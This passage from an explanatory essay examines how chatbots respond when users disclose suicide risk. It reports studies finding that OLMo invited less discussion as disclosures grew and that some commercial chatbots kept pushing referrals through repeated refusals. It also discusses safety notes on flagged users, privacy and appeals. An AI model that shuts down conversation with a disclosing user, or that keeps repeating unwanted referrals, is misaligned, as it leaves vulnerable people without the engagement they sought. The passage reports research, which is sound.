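People may also stop confiding because the chatbot responds badly. *Non-disclosing youth* found that young people in therapy in Australia who had told their clinician about suicidal thoughts were more likely to report a good working relationship with that clinician. The relationship may have encouraged them to disclose, or the clinician's good response may have improved the relationship.

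In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues examined how one model responded as users revealed more. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed one risk factor per turn over seven turns, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or past self-injury. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and recorded whether the reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek help, gave a specific resource and invited further discussion. They assessed 829 replies.

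Only 14% of the replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of an invitation after a disclosure of past self-injury fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh, when the client had disclosed the most. But clinical guidance recommends encouraging clients to keep talking, because asking about suicide doesn't plant the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts.

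Although the replies got worse in some ways, nearly all of them expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, and the odds that a reply acknowledged the risk rose by about 62% for every two turns. Only 41% named a specific resource. On the first turn, OLMo acknowledged past self-injury in an estimated 85% of cases but past suicidal thoughts in only 27%.

The study can't establish whether candour or the length of the conversation led OLMo to invite less discussion, because each new turn added another risk factor. It had no comparison with long conversations about a harmless topic such as gardening. It covered five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, and only one therapist assessed each reply. Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* explains that the team chose an open model so that other researchers could look inside it for the cause.

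Newer commercial chatbots behave differently. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined each referral to outside help, up to ten times. Fourteen of the chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. The other three were those that persisted longest with referrals. However, the scripted refusals included a direct statement that the user would rather keep talking to the chatbot, which makes such an offer much more likely. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that these chatbots would invite a user to continue unprompted.

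Nepal and colleagues found another way an honest answer could get an unhelpful reply. When users said they didn't want a referral, some chatbots repeated it and others dropped it. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged users to seek help asked what was stopping them. The carer in the survey could have answered that question, and a chatbot might then have helped look for someone to stay with the husband.

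### What the company remembers

Scoring people on their behaviour over time means keeping more information about honest users. If the invented monitor stored a note on everyone it flagged, 9,990 of the 10,790 notes (93%) would be about people who were not at acute risk. With that many different people flagged every month, a company would hold 10,790 notes at a time if it deleted them after a month, and about 129,000 if it kept them for a year.

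Users may not expect anyone to read what they write. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a woman in Florida who used Claude like a diary was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could see her chats. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, openness about the limits of privacy came second among seven qualities participants wanted in a chatbot, behind honesty about uncertainty and ahead of emotional warmth.

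Even a record that someone once sought help can discourage them from speaking. A reader of Speaking of Suicide had trouble getting a firearm permit years after seeing a psychiatrist, because the state required a psychiatrist's approval. The requirement may have been reasonable in this case, since the reader had been suicidal and had hidden it from the psychiatrist. But the reader concluded that a knowledgeable person would never tell anyone anything. The reader preferred AI partly because it "generates no paperwork", which is not true of a chatbot that keeps safety notes.

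Memory also helps users. Some of the survey's participants complained that chatbots forgot what they had said, and one felt worse as a result. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest letting users inspect, correct and delete summaries of their concerns. That would work well for notes that help users prepare for therapy. But if users could freely delete a safety record, someone hiding a risk could remove the evidence of it, and seeing the exact note could show them what the monitor reacts to.

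A reasonable compromise would be for the company to tell users that a safety note exists, describe its subject in general terms, let them dispute it, and delete it after a fixed period whether or not they ask. If a note said an honest user was suicidal when she had been writing about her sister, she could then correct it, though she would still have to accept the company keeping it for a while.

### Which remedies reduce which costs

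Milder responses, clearer explanations and appeals each address a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Milder responses | The harm from each false flag, and some fear of disclosure | The number of false flags |
| Explaining what follows a flag | Silence caused by exaggerated fears | Silence caused by accurate fears |
| Appeal | Wrongful bans and lasting mistakes in the record | The effort of appealing, and harm already done |
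| Shorter storage | The loss of privacy | Missed risks that develop slowly |

Milder responses probably help most when users' denials are true. Suggesting that a user talk to a friend may also work better than expected. In the survey, people whose chatbot had more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were also more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional. These are correlations, so people who already had a friend to call may have received or remembered more suggestions to contact one.

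Trusted Contact lets users choose a friend in advance, but NPR reports that someone in crisis may find it hard to set up. OpenAI says the contact can also withdraw at any time. The company could remind users about the feature when they are not in crisis, and tell them promptly if their contact withdraws.

Explaining what happens after a flag won't persuade the carer to speak if the flag really is likely to lead to a hospital admission. The company would then have to change how it responds to flags or help with the practical problem.

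An appeal works best when the user has evidence, such as proof of a job or a contract for a security test. A successful appeal can restore an account but can't undo a police visit. A company also can't let users win an appeal just by repeating that they meant no harm, since the people it was right to ban would say the same.

Appeals can also increase inequality. Suppose a company wrongly bans 50 fluent writers and 50 people who struggle to write in its working language. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second appeal, and 80% of appeals in each group succeed, 24 fluent writers get their accounts back but only 12 of the others. That leaves 26 fluent writers and 38 of the others wrongly banned. The company could find more of the 38 by rechecking a random sample of bans without waiting for appeals.
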